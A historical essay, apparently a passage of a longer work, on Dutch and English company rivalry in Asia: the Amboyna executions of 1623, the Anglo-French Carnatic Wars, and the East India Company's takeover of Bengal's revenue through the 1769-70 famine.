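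The Bandanese could hardly live on these terms. They grew little food and depended on visiting merchants for rice, which the VOC often failed to supply. As van Ittersum (2016) shows in *Debating Natural Law in the Banda Islands*, they kept selling to others and sought English help. The 1616 contract names Pulo Run among the islands it bound, but that December the people of Pulo Run surrendered their island to James I in exchange for his protection. The EIC sent too few ships to protect it.

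In February 1621 the VOC's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, arrived with sixteen warships and nearly a thousand soldiers and conquered Great Banda, where most of the nutmeg grew. He had forty-eight of the islands' leading men executed and shipped nearly eight hundred of their relatives to Batavia, the company's headquarters on Java, as slaves. Only about 1,000 of an estimated 15,000 inhabitants remained on the islands. The company divided the land among European tenants, many of them its own former soldiers, and imported slaves to work it.

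### Partners by treaty

By then the two companies were officially partners. They had been capturing each other's ships, and in July 1619 their governments made them share the trade. During the talks, James had assured the EIC that if the Dutch denied it fair terms, the quarrel would be "no longer the Company's, but of the State", according to British History Online's *East Indies, China and Japan*.

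The treaty gave the VOC two-thirds of the trade of Amboyna, Banda and the Moluccas, and the EIC one-third. Taxes on the spices would pay for the garrisons. A Council of Defence at Batavia, half Dutch and half English, would manage common business. Any dispute it could not settle would go to the companies in Europe, and then to the king and the States General.

The partnership worked badly. The EIC had promised ten warships but could not maintain them, and its merchants complained that the VOC was overcharging them for forts. When Coen left for home in early 1623, he told his successor to trust the English no more than open enemies. Negotiators in London had discussed letting each nation judge its own people in Asia, but they signed a new treaty without settling the companies' future relations.

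Sainsbury, in his *Preface* to the state papers of these years (1878), thinks a settlement at those talks might have prevented the deaths at Amboyna. But the negotiators signed only about two weeks before the first arrest, and no ship could have carried new terms to the island in time.

### Fifteen days in February and March

On 23 February 1623 the Dutch arrested Shichizō, a young Japanese soldier in the VOC's service, for asking about the fort's defences. Interrogators tied a cloth over his face and poured water on it, according to Adam Clulow's summary of his book *Amboina, 1623* (2019). He confessed that English merchants had recruited him to help them take the fort. The interrogators then tortured the other ten Japanese soldiers in the garrison, who said the same.

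Abel Price, the English surgeon, was already in a cell for trying to burn down a Dutchman's house while drunk. The Dutch showed him the injured Japanese and threatened him with worse, and he confessed too. The governor, Herman van Speult, then arrested Gabriel Towerson, the EIC's chief merchant on the island, and all his colleagues.

The most detailed account of what followed comes from the English survivors, who had strong reasons to make the Dutch look bad. Kerr's *Account of the Massacre of Amboina, in 1623* retells it. In this version, Edward Collins begged his interrogators to tell him what they wanted him to say. After the water torture he invented a plot but ran out of details. The fiscal, the company's prosecutor, suggested that the plan was to send two Japanese to each bastion and two to the governor's door. Someone in the room told the fiscal to let Collins speak for himself. Another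 prisoner, George Sharrock, signed a confession even though he had protested that he was at a different trading post on New Year's Day, when Towerson had supposedly sworn everyone to secrecy.

On 9 March (27 February in the calendar the English still used), a tribunal of VOC employees under Van Speult delivered its verdict. The executioner beheaded twenty or twenty-one men: ten Englishmen, the Indo-Portuguese overseer of the VOC's slaves, and nine or ten of the Japanese (nine in the EIC's account, ten in Clulow's). Eight Englishmen survived, including Collins, who was spared because he won a drawing of lots against two condemned colleagues.

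### Was there a plot?

English historians have mostly said there was no plot, while Dutch historians have said there was at least the beginning of one. All the evidence for a plot came from men the Dutch had tortured or threatened with torture. In its printed reply to the Dutch, which British History Online reproduces, the EIC pointed out that the VOC had seized every English chest on the island and found no incriminating letter. The English had three swords, two muskets and half a pound of powder, and the castle had about 200 Dutch soldiers.

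The Dutch answered that Towerson was waiting for an English ship to bring more men. But the English had announced at Batavia in January that they were leaving the Spice Islands, as *The "Amboyna Massacre" of 1623* (1960) notes. Coen's letter to his island governors eight days later did not mention the withdrawal, so Van Speult probably didn't know about it when he made the arrests. The EIC alleged that he learned of it before the executions, from an intercepted letter recalling Towerson, and went ahead with them anyway.

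The 1960 article still accepts that Van Speult sincerely believed in the plot. Van Speult, who had often had Towerson to dinner, reproached him for his betrayal. Towerson reportedly sighed that if it were to begin again, it should never be done. The Dutch historian F. W. Stapel took this reply as a sign of guilt, but it is weak evidence because Towerson had protested his innocence until his interrogators broke him.

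Clulow tries to explain the trial without deciding who was guilty. The VOC depended on Asian soldiers, slaves and settlers whom its officials did not trust, in a region where those officials felt surrounded. Clulow argues that fear led them to see a vast conspiracy behind a soldier's odd questions. Weststeijn (2021), reviewing Clulow's book, also stresses the role of the fiscal, Isaaq de Bruyn, who was new to the post, ambitious and incompetent.

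This account is more convincing than the EIC's belief that the VOC staged the trial to drive the English out, because it explains how a governor could sincerely act on such a poor case. Some of the English may have talked of revenge, but there is no good evidence of an organised plot.

### Who had the right to judge?

When the English president at Batavia demanded to know what authority Van Speult had acted under, the Dutch governor-general replied that it came from the States General. The VOC's charter let it appoint judges in its settlements, which included Amboyna. An anonymous Dutch pamphlet added that nothing in the 1619 treaty reserved such cases for the Council of Defence.

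The EIC cited the treaty's thirtieth article, which sent unsettled disputes to Europe and forbade the companies to proceed against each other in the meantime "by way of fact or hostility". The EIC also recalled that, after VOC officials whipped an Englishman, James had rejected any Dutch claim to sovereignty in the Indies, and that the Dutch negotiators had accepted his declaration.

The article, as the English quoted it, covers quarrels between the companies. It does not clearly cover an Englishman accused of a crime in a Dutch fort, so the VOC had an arguable claim to jurisdiction.

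The EIC's stronger argument was that even a court with jurisdiction had to follow Dutch law. It said that under this law, a prisoner's confession made under torture, or from fear of it, was not enough to justify torturing another prisoner. The case against the English began with such confessions. The Dutch pamphlet denied any excess and correctly noted that English courts sometimes had prisoners pressed to death under weights, but this did not answer the EIC's point about evidence.

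### How the states inherited the dispute

The news reached London on 29 May 1624, almost fifteen months after the executions. The EIC's governor insisted at first that the company's complaint was against the VOC, not the Dutch nation. But the EIC was too weak in Asia to force the VOC to pay, so it asked the king for help. James could hardly refuse, since the dead were his subjects and he had backed the treaty. He addressed his demand to the States General because the VOC held its powers from them.

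The States General had not ordered the trial and could not have stopped it, because Van Speult finished in fifteen days and a letter to Amsterdam and its reply took well over a year. The States General risked losing an ally against Spain if they defended him, and weakening the VOC's claim to govern its own forts if they denied his authority. They also had to rely on the VOC for most of their information.

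Maurice, by then Prince of Orange, argued that the state should not have to make amends for the faults of some of its subjects. Sir Dudley Carleton, the English ambassador at The Hague, had already told the EIC that a promise from the States General differed from a company's because, if the States General broke it, the king could take reprisals against the whole country. Maurice's position would have let a government benefit from a company's conquests without being held responsible for its crimes, while Carleton's meant that any distant official could cause a war.

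James gave the Dutch until 12 August to promise justice. He also offered to invest in the EIC himself and let its ships sail under the royal standard, but the company's members thought a trading partnership was beneath a king's dignity. The deadline passed. The States General said that the two sides' papers contradicted each other and proposed an inquiry at Amboyna. Carleton objected that this would take three or four years, and the EIC objected that it would send the witnesses back to the men who had tortured them.

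Some of the delay was deliberate. Carleton complained that Poppen, whom he counted among the three men who ran the VOC, was one of the deputies handling the affair. Yet the States General banned the Dutch pamphlet and offered 400 guilders for the name of its author or printer. The VOC's directors were dismayed to lose support they had always had, whether they were right or wrong.

In September English commissioners found the executed men innocent, and James ordered VOC ships seized. His secretary of state, Sir Edward Conway, had already warned that if the Dutch retaliated, the result would "not differ a hair from an open war". In November the EIC reported that seven or eight armed Dutch ships were coming and that only two of the king's ships guarded the Channel. Conway replied that the king had no money to send more. The Dutch ships sailed past unharmed. The States General ordered Van Speult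 and his fellow judges home to stand trial, and James died in March 1625 without seeing anyone punished.

### From a trial to a "massacre"

While the EIC waited for the king to act, it took its case to the public. In late 1624 it ordered 3,000 copies of its *True Relation* of the affair, 2,000 in English and 1,000 in Dutch, with the company's arms on the front to show that it stood by the contents. Privy councillors received specially bound copies. James allowed the printing on condition that it contained no bitterness against the Dutch government.

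The alliance also kept the word "massacre" out of print, according to *Inventing the Amboyna Massacre*, so the company conveyed the idea with woodcuts of the tortures and with stories of martyrdom and miracles. Early in 1625 it commissioned a painting of the tortures, and there were plans for a play. The Privy Council stopped both after Dutch ministers warned of a riot.

The historian Alison Games argues in History Today that this campaign helped define "massacre", then still a new word in English, as a cruel killing by people whom the victims had reason to trust. That meaning suited a story about Englishmen killed by their allies and business partners. The story paid little attention to the Japanese soldiers and the slave overseer who died beside the English.

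Later governments and writers used the story whenever England fought the Dutch. Three accounts appeared between 1651 and 1653, around the start of the First Anglo-Dutch War, and more followed before the second war. The *True Relation* was reissued with official approval in 1672, and John Dryden turned the case into a play in 1673. English writers were still using the story against the Afrikaners during the Boer War.

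The first of these wars ended in 1654 with a peace treaty in which the Dutch promised to punish anyone involved in the Amboyna executions who was still alive. That August, commissioners from both countries finally settled the companies' claims, awarding £3,615 to the victims' heirs and £85,000 to the EIC. The company had hoped for much more. In a list of its losses drawn up after 1649 and printed in *A Calendar of the Court Minutes*, seven items alone come to more than £820,000, including £600,000 for trade lost to a Dutch blockade of Bantam on Java.

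### What Amboyna did not cause

In 1624 James had a reason to fight over the executions, but he lacked the money and needed the Dutch, so no war followed. The war that began in 1652 was mainly about shipping and trade nearer home, though Amboyna made good propaganda for it. The English had decided to leave the Spice Islands a month before Shichizō's arrest, so the executions did not drive them out.

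The EIC was already trading heavily in India at the time of the Amboyna executions. In the years around them, it sent as many as 200,000 Spanish silver coins in a single consignment to Surat to buy Indian goods. It was also still trading in the archipelago half a century later, when its merchants at Bantam bought nearly four million pounds of pepper between October 1672 and November 1674. This evidence contradicts the most persistent claim about Amboyna, that it drove the EIC to India and so led to the British Empire there. In *Inventing the English Massacre*, Games finds that historians argued this well into the twentieth century, and The Spectator's *How a humiliating defeat secured Britain its empire* (2023) repeats a version of it.

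## The Carnatic Wars, 1746-1763: companies fight for Britain and France

After the Amboyna executions the East India Company (EIC) asked its king for warships, but he had no money to send them. It asked again in 1744, shortly before Britain and France went to war, and a royal squadron left for India that May. Over the next nineteen years the EIC fought the French East India Company in three wars in the Carnatic, the country behind India's south-eastern coast. These wars resemble a proxy war, in which states fight a rival by supporting someone else's army, except that for several of those years the British and French governments were trying to stop the fighting.

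### Two companies and a weakening empire

The EIC's headquarters on this coast was Madras, and the French company's was Pondicherry, farther south. Each governed a fortified town and little of the land around it. Both traded with Mughal permission and were therefore legally subject to the provincial governors, according to *Chapter 1. The Beginnings*, an account of the Europeans in India.

The governors were also becoming independent. In theory, the nawab (provincial ruler) of the Carnatic answered to the Nizam, the viceroy of the Deccan, who answered to the emperor in Delhi. By the 1740s, however, the Nizam ran his own state. In 1743, after a relative murdered the previous nawab of the Carnatic, the Nizam gave the position to an outsider, Anwar-ud-din. The old ruling family still held forts in the province and wanted it back.

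The French Crown controlled its company much more tightly than the British Crown controlled the EIC. It had effectively nationalised the company in 1720. A royal commissioner supervised the business, and a minister could give orders to its governors without asking the directors. The company was also short of capital. It bought each year's cargoes with borrowed money and repaid the loans from that year's sales, so losing a single season's ships could stop its trade.

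### The first war, 1744-1748

The French directors wanted to stay out of any war between the British and French kings. In 1742 Henry Lowther, a former EIC employee living in France, drafted a neutrality agreement with two of the directors. The EIC's chairman was willing to accept local truces between settlements, but he also wanted royal warships in Indian waters because the French ships were "now loaden richly".

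When war broke out, Joseph-François Dupleix, the governor of Pondicherry, tried again to arrange a truce between the companies. The English at Madras replied that they had no authority to agree. A truce would not have bound the Royal Navy, whose squadron soon captured French merchant ships, including several that carried much of Dupleix's private fortune. Dupleix persuaded the nawab, Anwar-ud-din, to forbid an attack on Pondicherry, but the nawab had no navy to protect French ships.

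Dupleix also appealed to La Bourdonnais, who governed the French islands in the Indian Ocean. La Bourdonnais armed eight company merchant ships and one local vessel, manned them with about 3,000 men and landed near Madras in September 1746. The EIC had economised on defence for years, and had dismissed a governor of Bombay for fortifying his city. The British squadron had sailed to Bengal, and Madras had a garrison of only 300. The town surrendered after a short bombardment that killed six people.

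La Bourdonnais and Dupleix then quarrelled over Madras. La Bourdonnais promised to return the town for a ransom of 1.1 million pagodas, gold coins worth more than £400,000 in all, and a further 100,000 for himself. Dupleix claimed authority over every French possession in India, but La Bourdonnais held a naval commission and would not take orders from a company employee. Their superiors had made the dispute worse by giving conflicting orders about three more ships that arrived from France, which the company had assigned to Dupleix and the minister to La Bourdonnais. In October a storm wrecked much of La Bourdonnais's fleet. He left, and Dupleix cancelled the ransom treaty and kept the town.

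Anwar-ud-din had forbidden the French attack on Madras and sent an army to punish the French for it. About 450 French soldiers, with some sepoys (Indian soldiers whom Europeans armed and drilled), forded the Adiyar river and routed a force perhaps ten times as large. Sixty years earlier, when the EIC attacked the Mughals in Bengal and lost, a third of its infantry carried pikes, and a cannon might fire fifteen rounds in an hour. By 1746 every soldier had a musket and bayonet, and a light field gun could fire ten rounds in a minute. A few hundred infantry could now stand against cavalry in the open, so the small forces that a trading company could afford were worth hiring.

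The EIC asked London for more help, and in 1748 Admiral Edward Boscawen arrived with a large fleet and a plan of operations that the company had written. He besieged Pondicherry with about 4,000 Europeans. Only 750 of them were EIC infantry; most of the rest were soldiers, marines and sailors in the king's pay. His engineers chose a bad position, the monsoon approached, and he gave up after losing 816 of his 2,750 infantry, most of them to disease. Soon afterwards news arrived from Europe that Britain and France had made peace. Under the Treaty of Aix-la-Chapelle, the French returned Madras, Dupleix's only conquest, to the EIC.

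### The second war: fighting during a peace

The peace left both companies with idle soldiers. In the spring of 1749 the EIC sent some of its soldiers to support Shahji, a deposed king of Tanjore, who promised to give the company a small coastal fort and cover its expenses. No one in Tanjore rallied to him. The EIC took the fort, came to terms with the reigning king and pensioned Shahji off.

Dupleix made the same kind of bargain on a larger scale. The Nizam of Hyderabad had died in 1748, and his son Nasir Jang and grandson Muzaffar Jang both claimed the succession. Muzaffar Jang allied with Chanda Sahib, a member of the Carnatic's former ruling family. Dupleix lent them about 2,000 sepoys, whose pay Chanda Sahib promised to reimburse, and some 500 European and African soldiers. In August 1749 this army killed Anwar-ud-din at Ambur. His son Muhammad Ali fled south to Trichinopoly.

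John Shovlin's *‘No more victories! No more conquests!’* explains why Dupleix wanted territory. Dupleix had warned his superiors that trade could no longer cover the company's costs, so it needed subjects to tax. He would lend troops to a claimant, who would win a province and grant the company some districts whose land revenue would pay for the troops.

But the revenue depended on winning. In the winter of 1749 Dupleix raised 300,000 rupees, a third of it his own money, secured on the taxes of certain districts. Instead of attacking Muhammad Ali, Chanda Sahib spent the season trying to extort money from Tanjore, and most of what he got went on bonuses for French officers. Dupleix had to find another 300,000 rupees. In April 1750, with Nasir Jang's army in front of them, thirteen newly arrived officers demanded the same bonus and left the camp when they did not get it, and the French had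 to retreat.

Dupleix's gains also provoked the EIC. Muzaffar Jang had granted the French the villages around Fort St David, the EIC's other main settlement on the coast, which would have cut the English off from the weavers who supplied their cloth. In October 1749 the EIC's council decided to support Muhammad Ali, who granted the same villages to the English, so each company now held a legal title from a ruler whom the other called a rebel.

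For a time Dupleix was winning. In December 1750 conspirators in Nasir Jang's army shot him during a French attack, and Muzaffar Jang became Nizam. He named Dupleix his deputy for all India south of the Krishna river. When Muzaffar Jang died the next year, French troops under Charles de Bussy supported his successor, Salabat Jang. EBSCO describes Bussy as the virtual ruler of Hyderabad until his recall in 1758.

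The French did worse in the Carnatic. In 1751 Robert Clive, a young EIC officer, took Chanda Sahib's capital, Arcot, with about 210 European soldiers and a few sepoys, and held its fort through a seven-week siege. In 1752 Chanda Sahib died and about 600 French soldiers surrendered near Trichinopoly. Dupleix found new allies, notably the kingdom of Mysore, which promised to cover his troops' expenses and pay 1.5 million rupees if they captured Trichinopoly. His troops besieged the city for more than a year but failed to take it.

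Between 1750 and 1753 Dupleix received more reinforcements than the EIC's army at Madras, although his admirers later blamed Paris for sending him too few soldiers. About 2,500 recruits reached him from France, while the Madras army received fewer than 2,200 men, including those it borrowed from Bengal and Bombay.

### Why Paris recalled Dupleix

Dupleix had promised an early peace in almost every report since 1749, so the surrender of 1752 destroyed his credibility at home. Shovlin quotes the instructions the company's royal commissioner sent Dupleix that year: "No more victories! No more conquests!" The commissioner wanted merchandise and a slightly larger dividend instead.

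Dupleix then damaged his own case by writing a long letter to the governor of Madras, setting out his claim to authority over southern India, and suggesting that his directors send a copy to London. They did, and the EIC passed it to the British government with a warning that the EIC could hardly keep a footing on the coast while Dupleix remained. British diplomats complained to the French. In June 1753 the French ambassador privately told the Duke of Newcastle, a leading British minister, that the EIC could stop worrying about Dupleix.

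Indian allies had also given villages to Dupleix, his wife and her relatives, although French law forbade such gifts. When Paris issued new decrees against the practice, he protested angrily. This was another case of the principal-agent problem, and a severe one. People in France came to believe that a nawab's gifts counted for more in Pondicherry than the company's orders.

The minister, Machault, decided to remove Dupleix and did not tell the French directors, though Shovlin writes that the directors removed him. Dupleix's replacement, Charles Godeheu, reached Pondicherry in August 1754 with 2,000 soldiers and orders to make peace if he could.

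### The companies' truce

The companies had been negotiating in London since mid-1753. Both wanted to stop an expensive war that was driving down their share prices, and their governments feared that it would spread to Europe. The French offered to recognise Muhammad Ali and abandon Dupleix's claim to the south. But they insisted on keeping the districts around Masulipatam, farther up the coast, and the EIC refused to let them have so much land.

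The two sets of directors agreed more easily about future wars. The French proposed that all ships and settlements east of the Cape of Good Hope should stay neutral, even if Britain and France were at war. The EIC's directors were willing and nearly persuaded Newcastle. But the British cabinet refused twice, because neutrality would protect the weaker navy.

In India, Godeheu and the governor of Madras, Thomas Saunders, agreed a truce in October 1754 and a provisional treaty in December. Under the treaty, the companies were to stay out of Indian rulers' quarrels and hold equal territory. Neither had to hand anything over until the terms were approved in Europe, which never happened. Shovlin explains that fighting between French and British colonists in North America overtook the talks.

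Shovlin thinks a lasting settlement might have produced separate spheres of trade and left sovereignty in Indian hands. The directors' letters support him, since the directors plainly disliked conquest, but Godeheu's letters do not. The day before he signed the treaty, he assured Bussy that it was only meant to gain time and that the French must not lose an inch of territory. The French then held districts said to yield 6.8 million rupees a year, and a company used to that income would have found it hard to go back to relying on trade in cloth and pepper.

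### The third war, 1756-1763

The British government had meanwhile sent four warships with 900 of the king's troops in March 1754, after learning that Godeheu was taking an unusually large force. Stringer Lawrence, the EIC's commander at Trichinopoly, had 855 European soldiers that February, so the royal troops roughly doubled the British strength.

When Britain and France went to war again in 1756, both governments sent regular regiments and fleets. The Comte de Lally, a French royal general, arrived in 1758 with instructions to fight and to reform the company's administration. He recalled Bussy from Hyderabad and besieged Madras, but a British fleet relieved it in February 1759. After a third indecisive battle that September, the French fleet left the coast and did not return.

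Lally now had little hope of fresh men or money. On 22 January 1760, at Wandiwash, he fought Eyre Coote, an officer of the British royal army who commanded both the king's and the company's troops. Coote had about 1,900 European infantry and 2,100 sepoys. Lally had more Europeans, about 2,250, but only 1,300 sepoys, and his 3,000 Maratha allies did little to help. Lally lost at least 600 men, and Coote lost 192. Coote then besieged Pondicherry, which ran short of food and surrendered in January 1761.

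Under the 1763 Treaty of Paris, France recovered the trading posts it had held at the start of 1749 and gave up everything Dupleix had added. The kings of Britain and France also agreed to recognise Muhammad Ali as the lawful nawab of the Carnatic, a decision that had once belonged to the Nizam.

### Was it a proxy war?

The description of companies fighting for Britain and France fits the first war badly. British and French forces fought openly, and the EIC directed the Crown as much as the Crown directed it. The company drew the state in by requesting both squadrons, and it chose Boscawen's targets. The French minister used the French company's merchant ships as a navy, though La Bourdonnais and Dupleix each hoped to profit personally from Madras.

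The second war has a better claim, since Europeans fought each other behind Indian claimants while their countries were at peace. They took seriously the pretence that they were serving Indian rulers. When Dupleix captured a company of Swiss soldiers at sea on their way to join the EIC, Godeheu released them at once, because no one could pretend that ships off Pondicherry were serving a nawab. But the companies were the sponsors. Dupleix and the council at Madras chose the aims, and the companies and their Indian allies paid nearly all the costs until 1754.

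It is also doubtful that the Indian claimants were the proxies. Early in 1750 Chanda Sahib treated the French as hired troops. He negotiated with Tanjore without consulting their officers and forbade an assault that their commander wanted. His son offered the English governor land and more favours than the French enjoyed. Muhammad Ali kept Dupleix talking for four months in 1751 while he collected the harvest revenue, and passed the correspondence to the EIC. Morari Rao, a Maratha commander, fought for Muhammad Ali, then joined Dupleix for 125,000 rupees a month, and finally took 300,000 rupees to go home. Only rulers who could not survive without European troops, such as Salabat Jang, became anything like puppets.

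The war was hard to stop. At peace talks in January 1754, Dupleix presented terms he expected the English to reject. He had just told Bussy that war in the Carnatic would keep the English too busy to interfere in the Deccan. His directors in Paris could not restrain him, and it took a minister, a new governor and 2,000 soldiers to do it. The third war was between Britain and France themselves, and the companies' armies fought as part of the national forces.

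### What royal troops cost the companies

The king's regiments saved the EIC on this coast but also left it less free to decide whom it fought. In 1753 the cabinet rejected neutrality, which meant that the company would be at war with France whenever Britain was, even if its directors objected to the expense.

Lines of command also became confused. Clive returned to India in 1755 as a company official who also held a royal lieutenant-colonelcy valid only in India, according to The Victorian Web's review of William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy*. In 1757 the Crown's law officers had to advise on who owned the spoils when royal and company forces fought together. Their advice implied that two wars were legally going on at once, as *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* recounts.

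The same research note argues that dealing with the French also made the EIC think of itself more as a sovereign. In the company's minutes, discussion of its sovereign rights rose sharply in 1753, during the peace talks, and again in 1765. These counts are better evidence of when the directors discussed their rights than of how strongly they believed in them. But the directors did defend those rights in 1769, when the Crown wanted a naval commander to have a vote on the company's councils in India and they refused. They let him join only in discussions of war and peace, and only when the king's forces were involved.

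## How the East India Company became the ruler of Bengal, 1757-1772

In the Carnatic, the EIC had lent troops to one claimant to a throne and taken land and money in return. In 1757 it made the same kind of bargain in Bengal, a much richer province that had supplied most of the company's trade since the 1720s. By 1765 it held the right to collect taxes in Bengal and in neighbouring Bihar and Orissa.

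### The quarrel over Calcutta

Siraj ud-Daulah, who became nawab of Bengal in 1756, had two complaints against the English at Calcutta. They were sheltering a finance official whose money he wanted, and they had strengthened the town's fortifications against his orders. According to Open Magazine's *East India Company* (2019), a review of Dalrymple's *The Anarchy*, the English did the building work because they had heard of French ships at sea and wrongly expected an attack. The directors in London had told their men to ask the nawab's permission before building, but the man in charge ignored them.

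Siraj captured Calcutta that summer. His men locked their English prisoners in a small cell overnight, and most died. Aitchison's *A Collection of Treaties, Engagements, and Sunnuds* repeats the traditional count of 146 prisoners and 23 survivors, though later historians think the cell held perhaps half as many prisoners.

In January 1757 a force from Madras under Robert Clive and Admiral Charles Watson retook Calcutta, and in February the nawab, Siraj-ud-Daulah, made peace. He restored the company's trading posts, exempted its goods from duty, and let it fortify the town and mint coins. These terms gave the EIC nearly everything it could want as a trading company. But Britain and France were at war again, and when Clive attacked the French settlement of Chandernagore, Siraj sent the French arms and money. The English then began looking for someone to replace him as nawab.

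### The bankers and Plassey

Some of Siraj's own courtiers also wanted a new nawab, including the Jagat Seths, a family of bankers who lent to the nawabs and whom Siraj had threatened. Thomas Gidney, reviewing Dalrymple's book for LSE, calls them the instigators of the plot. Aitchison attributes it to the nawab's chief officers, but in both accounts the conspiracy began at court and the company joined it. The conspirators chose Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's generals, to replace him. The bankers also had a commercial motive if, as Open Magazine suggests, capital was safer with the company than with the quarrelling rulers of a broken empire.

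A merchant whom the English called Omichund knew of the plot and demanded a large share of the proceeds. Clive showed him a false treaty that promised it. Watson signed only the real treaty, and an English account in the Qatar Digital Library praises both Watson's delicacy and the trick.

The Gazette, the British government's newspaper, printed the real treaty in February 1758. In it, Mir Jafar promised 10 million rupees to the company for its losses at Calcutta and 7.7 million to the town's English, Indian and Armenian inhabitants. Outside the treaty, he gave 5 million to the fleet and army. Together these sums came to about £2.8 million at the newspaper's exchange rate. He also granted the company land around Calcutta, barred the French from Bengal, and agreed to pay for English troops whenever he sent for them.

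Under the treaty, Mir Jafar owed the company the money for removing Siraj. The Lowy Institute's review of *The Anarchy* says instead that Bengali bankers paid it more than £4 million. That figure is higher than the treaty sum, probably because it includes private presents to Clive and other officials.

On 23 June 1757 Clive, with about 3,000 men, fought Siraj's army of perhaps 50,000 at Plassey. Much of the nawab's army did not fight because its commanders were in the plot. Siraj fled, and Mir Jafar's son had him killed a few days later.

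### From one nawab to the next

Mir Jafar found less in the treasury than he had promised to pay. He taxed his subjects harshly and looked for another European ally. He secretly encouraged the VOC, which sent seven ships from Batavia in 1759. Britain and the Dutch Republic were at peace, so Clive got the nawab to order the ships away and then attacked them on the pretext of enforcing that order. The VOC lost and agreed to pay an indemnity.

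In 1760 the company replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who handed over three districts worth more than £600,000 a year. The new nawab soon quarrelled with the company's employees, who claimed the company's exemption from duty for their private trade and so could undersell Indian merchants. He abolished the duties for everyone, which removed the employees' advantage, and in 1763 he and the company went to war.

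The company made Mir Jafar nawab of Bengal again. In July 1763 the council at Calcutta agreed to send him troops whenever he asked, without charging him for their expenses. But by September 1764 he had agreed to pay 500,000 rupees a month, about £62,500, towards the company's army.

Mir Qasim fled to Awadh, the large state west of Bihar. Its ruler, Shuja ud-Daulah, and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam, took up his cause. At Buxar in October 1764, around 7,000 company troops defeated nearly 40,000 men, according to the National Army Museum. Buxar tested the company's troops more than Plassey had, because this time the opposing army fought. The defeat also left the emperor in need of a protector. The company returned most of Awadh to Shuja ud-Daulah and assigned the rest to Shah Alam.

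### Revenue for the company, government for the nawab

Mughal provincial government had two branches. The nawab, as governor, commanded the army, kept order and punished crime. The diwan collected the revenue and judged disputes over property. The emperor had traditionally appointed a different man to each office so that neither could become too strong.

The EIC took control of the army first. When Mir Jafar died in early 1765, his son Najm ud-Daulah had to accept a treaty before the company would support his succession. The treaty limited him to the troops he needed for ceremony, tax collection and civil government. In its part of the treaty, the company said its own soldiers would be more dependable than his and "less expensive to him". He also had to appoint a deputy, Muhammad Reza Khan, to manage his affairs, and could not dismiss him without the consent of the company's council.

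On 12 August 1765 Shah Alam granted the company the diwani, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, "from generation to generation, for ever and ever". The company guaranteed him 2.6 million rupees a year and agreed to pay the costs of the nawab's government. It could keep whatever revenue remained, because it had to maintain a large army to protect the provinces.

The nawab accepted about 5.4 million rupees a year for his household and government. He agreed to let a deputy spend two-thirds of it, which was for horsemen, guards and display. He remained responsible for order and criminal justice but had no army to enforce them. The company had the soldiers and controlled the taxes, though it could still say that the nawab governed.

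Clive told the directors that keeping a nawab in office also had a diplomatic use. It would avoid offending other Europeans, who might otherwise refuse to recognise the company as ruler and withhold their payments. In private he wrote more bluntly in 1765 that "We must indeed become the Nabobs ourselves in Fact, if not in Name".

The company's promise to pay for the nawab's government did little to protect him. The company cut his allowance to 4.2 million rupees in 1766, 3.2 million in 1770 and 1.6 million in 1772. The first two cuts came when a younger nawab succeeded. A British official later wrote, in the Qatar Digital Library's *Abstract of Letters from India 1870*, that the change differed from conquest only because the nawab was too weak to resist it.

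### Taxes, soldiers and cloth

Before Plassey, the EIC bought Indian goods mainly with silver from Europe, and its finances were modest. The House of Commons Committee of Secrecy examined them in its *Third Report* of 1773. In the five years before 1756, the company's civil and military costs at all its Asian settlements averaged £315,446 a year. Its accounts for 1756 showed a surplus of £182,365, but £105,000 of that was old payments and concessions to the British government that it still counted as assets.

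After 1765 the money went round differently:

1. The company collected taxes in Bengal.
2. It used them to pay its soldiers and officials there, and sent some of the money to its other settlements and to China.
3. With what remained it bought cloth, silk and other goods, and shipped them to London for sale.
4. The soldiers protected the revenue, and in a successful war they could win more of it.

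The committee's figures show how quickly the company switched from paying Bengal's weavers with silver to paying them with taxes collected in Bengal. It exported bullion worth £795,007 in the year to March 1757 and none in the year to March 1768. Over the same period, its annual sales rose from about £2.1 million to £2.7 million, and they passed £3.5 million the following year.

These sales look more profitable than they were. The committee could not separate the costs of trade from the costs of rule, because the company had mixed them under almost every heading. It listed the cost of raising recruits in Britain, on average £17,505 a year, under merchandise, and the £24,026 for shipping them to India under freight. Silver exports also resumed after 1768, at between £160,000 and £303,000 a year. The fourth step worked only if a war brought in more than it cost, which the war of 1767-69 against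 Mysore did not.

### How large was the army?

The EIC's forces grew with its revenue, but writers often cite a large figure for their size under the wrong year. The encyclopedia article *Indian Army* gives separate figures for the armies of Bengal, Madras and Bombay in 1763 and 1805, and an Indian textbook from NIOS gives a combined total for 1824.

| Date | Approximate size | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
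| 1763 | 18,000 | The company's three armies |
| 1769 | 50,000 | Clive's figure, in a speech to Parliament |
| 1778 | 81,000 | Indian and European soldiers, including royal troops |
| 1805 | 154,500 | The company's three armies |
| 1824 | 200,000 | The company's three armies |
| Eve of the 1857 rebellion | 311,000 | Indian troops, including 39,000 military police |

The Lowy Institute, following Dalrymple, puts the company's army at nearly 200,000 in 1803, twice the size of the British army. This is possible only if the count includes irregulars or other forces outside the three regular armies. Popular accounts also give 260,000 for 1803, which is too high, since the army had only about 200,000 men two decades later. It reached 260,000 sometime between 1824 and 1857. Cartwright, in *The Armies of the East India Company*, more safely says that the company "eventually" employed over 250,000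 men.

Most of these soldiers were Indian from the start. On the Coromandel coast in 1767, the company had about 15,500 sepoys and 2,500 Europeans. The size of the company's army relative to the British army therefore reflects how many Indians the company could afford to hire, and Bengal's taxes paid for a large share of them.

### The famine of 1769-70

The rains were poor in 1768 and failed in the autumn of 1769. By the summer of 1770 people in much of Bengal and Bihar were starving. Morrisette's *No Occasion for Coffins* recounts that London newspapers printed an anonymous letter in 1771 in which a company employee in Calcutta described the famine.

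Nobody knows how many people died. The Environment & Society Portal gives the highest common estimate, up to ten million people, or a third of the population. The fraction goes back to Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772 and reported the loss of at least a third of the inhabitants. He had no census, so any death toll based on his fraction depends on a guess at the population. Ten million deaths would imply about 30 million people, but Clive spoke of 20 million subjects in 1769, and some modern accounts say 10 million, which would mean about three million deaths. The historian Rajat Datta, who thinks the worst mortality was confined to certain districts, estimates about 1.2 million deaths.

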